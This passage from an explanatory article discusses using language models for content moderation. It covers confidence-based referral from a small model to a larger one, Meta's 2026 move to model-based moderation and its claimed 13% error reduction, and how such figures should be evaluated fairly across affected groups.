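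A platform could use the cheap model for most posts and refer the uncertain ones to the expensive model. When Paschalides and colleagues tried this with a small model called Laya and GPT-6 Sol, agreement with the labels improved on all three datasets they tested. But this method refers only the posts on which the small model has low confidence, and Casanova and colleagues found that models can have high confidence in wrong answers.

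### Meta's move to language models

In 2026 Meta began moving moderation work to language models. It claims they make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but accounts from staff contradict this. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, has been looking into the change.

If the 13% is a relative reduction, the models make 87 mistakes for every 100 that reviewers make. That would be an improvement, but the total doesn't show who the mistakes affect. For example, a model could make fewer mistakes overall and still remove more posts in which people describe racism they have experienced.

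The figure also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta's 2025 training materials wrongly allowed a post containing a slur against a transgender girl, so auditors who relied on them would have marked a model wrong for removing it. A more convincing comparison would have reviewers and models apply the current policy to the same posts, then have people check the decisions without knowing which were the models'. It would also count wrongful removals and missed attacks separately for each group.
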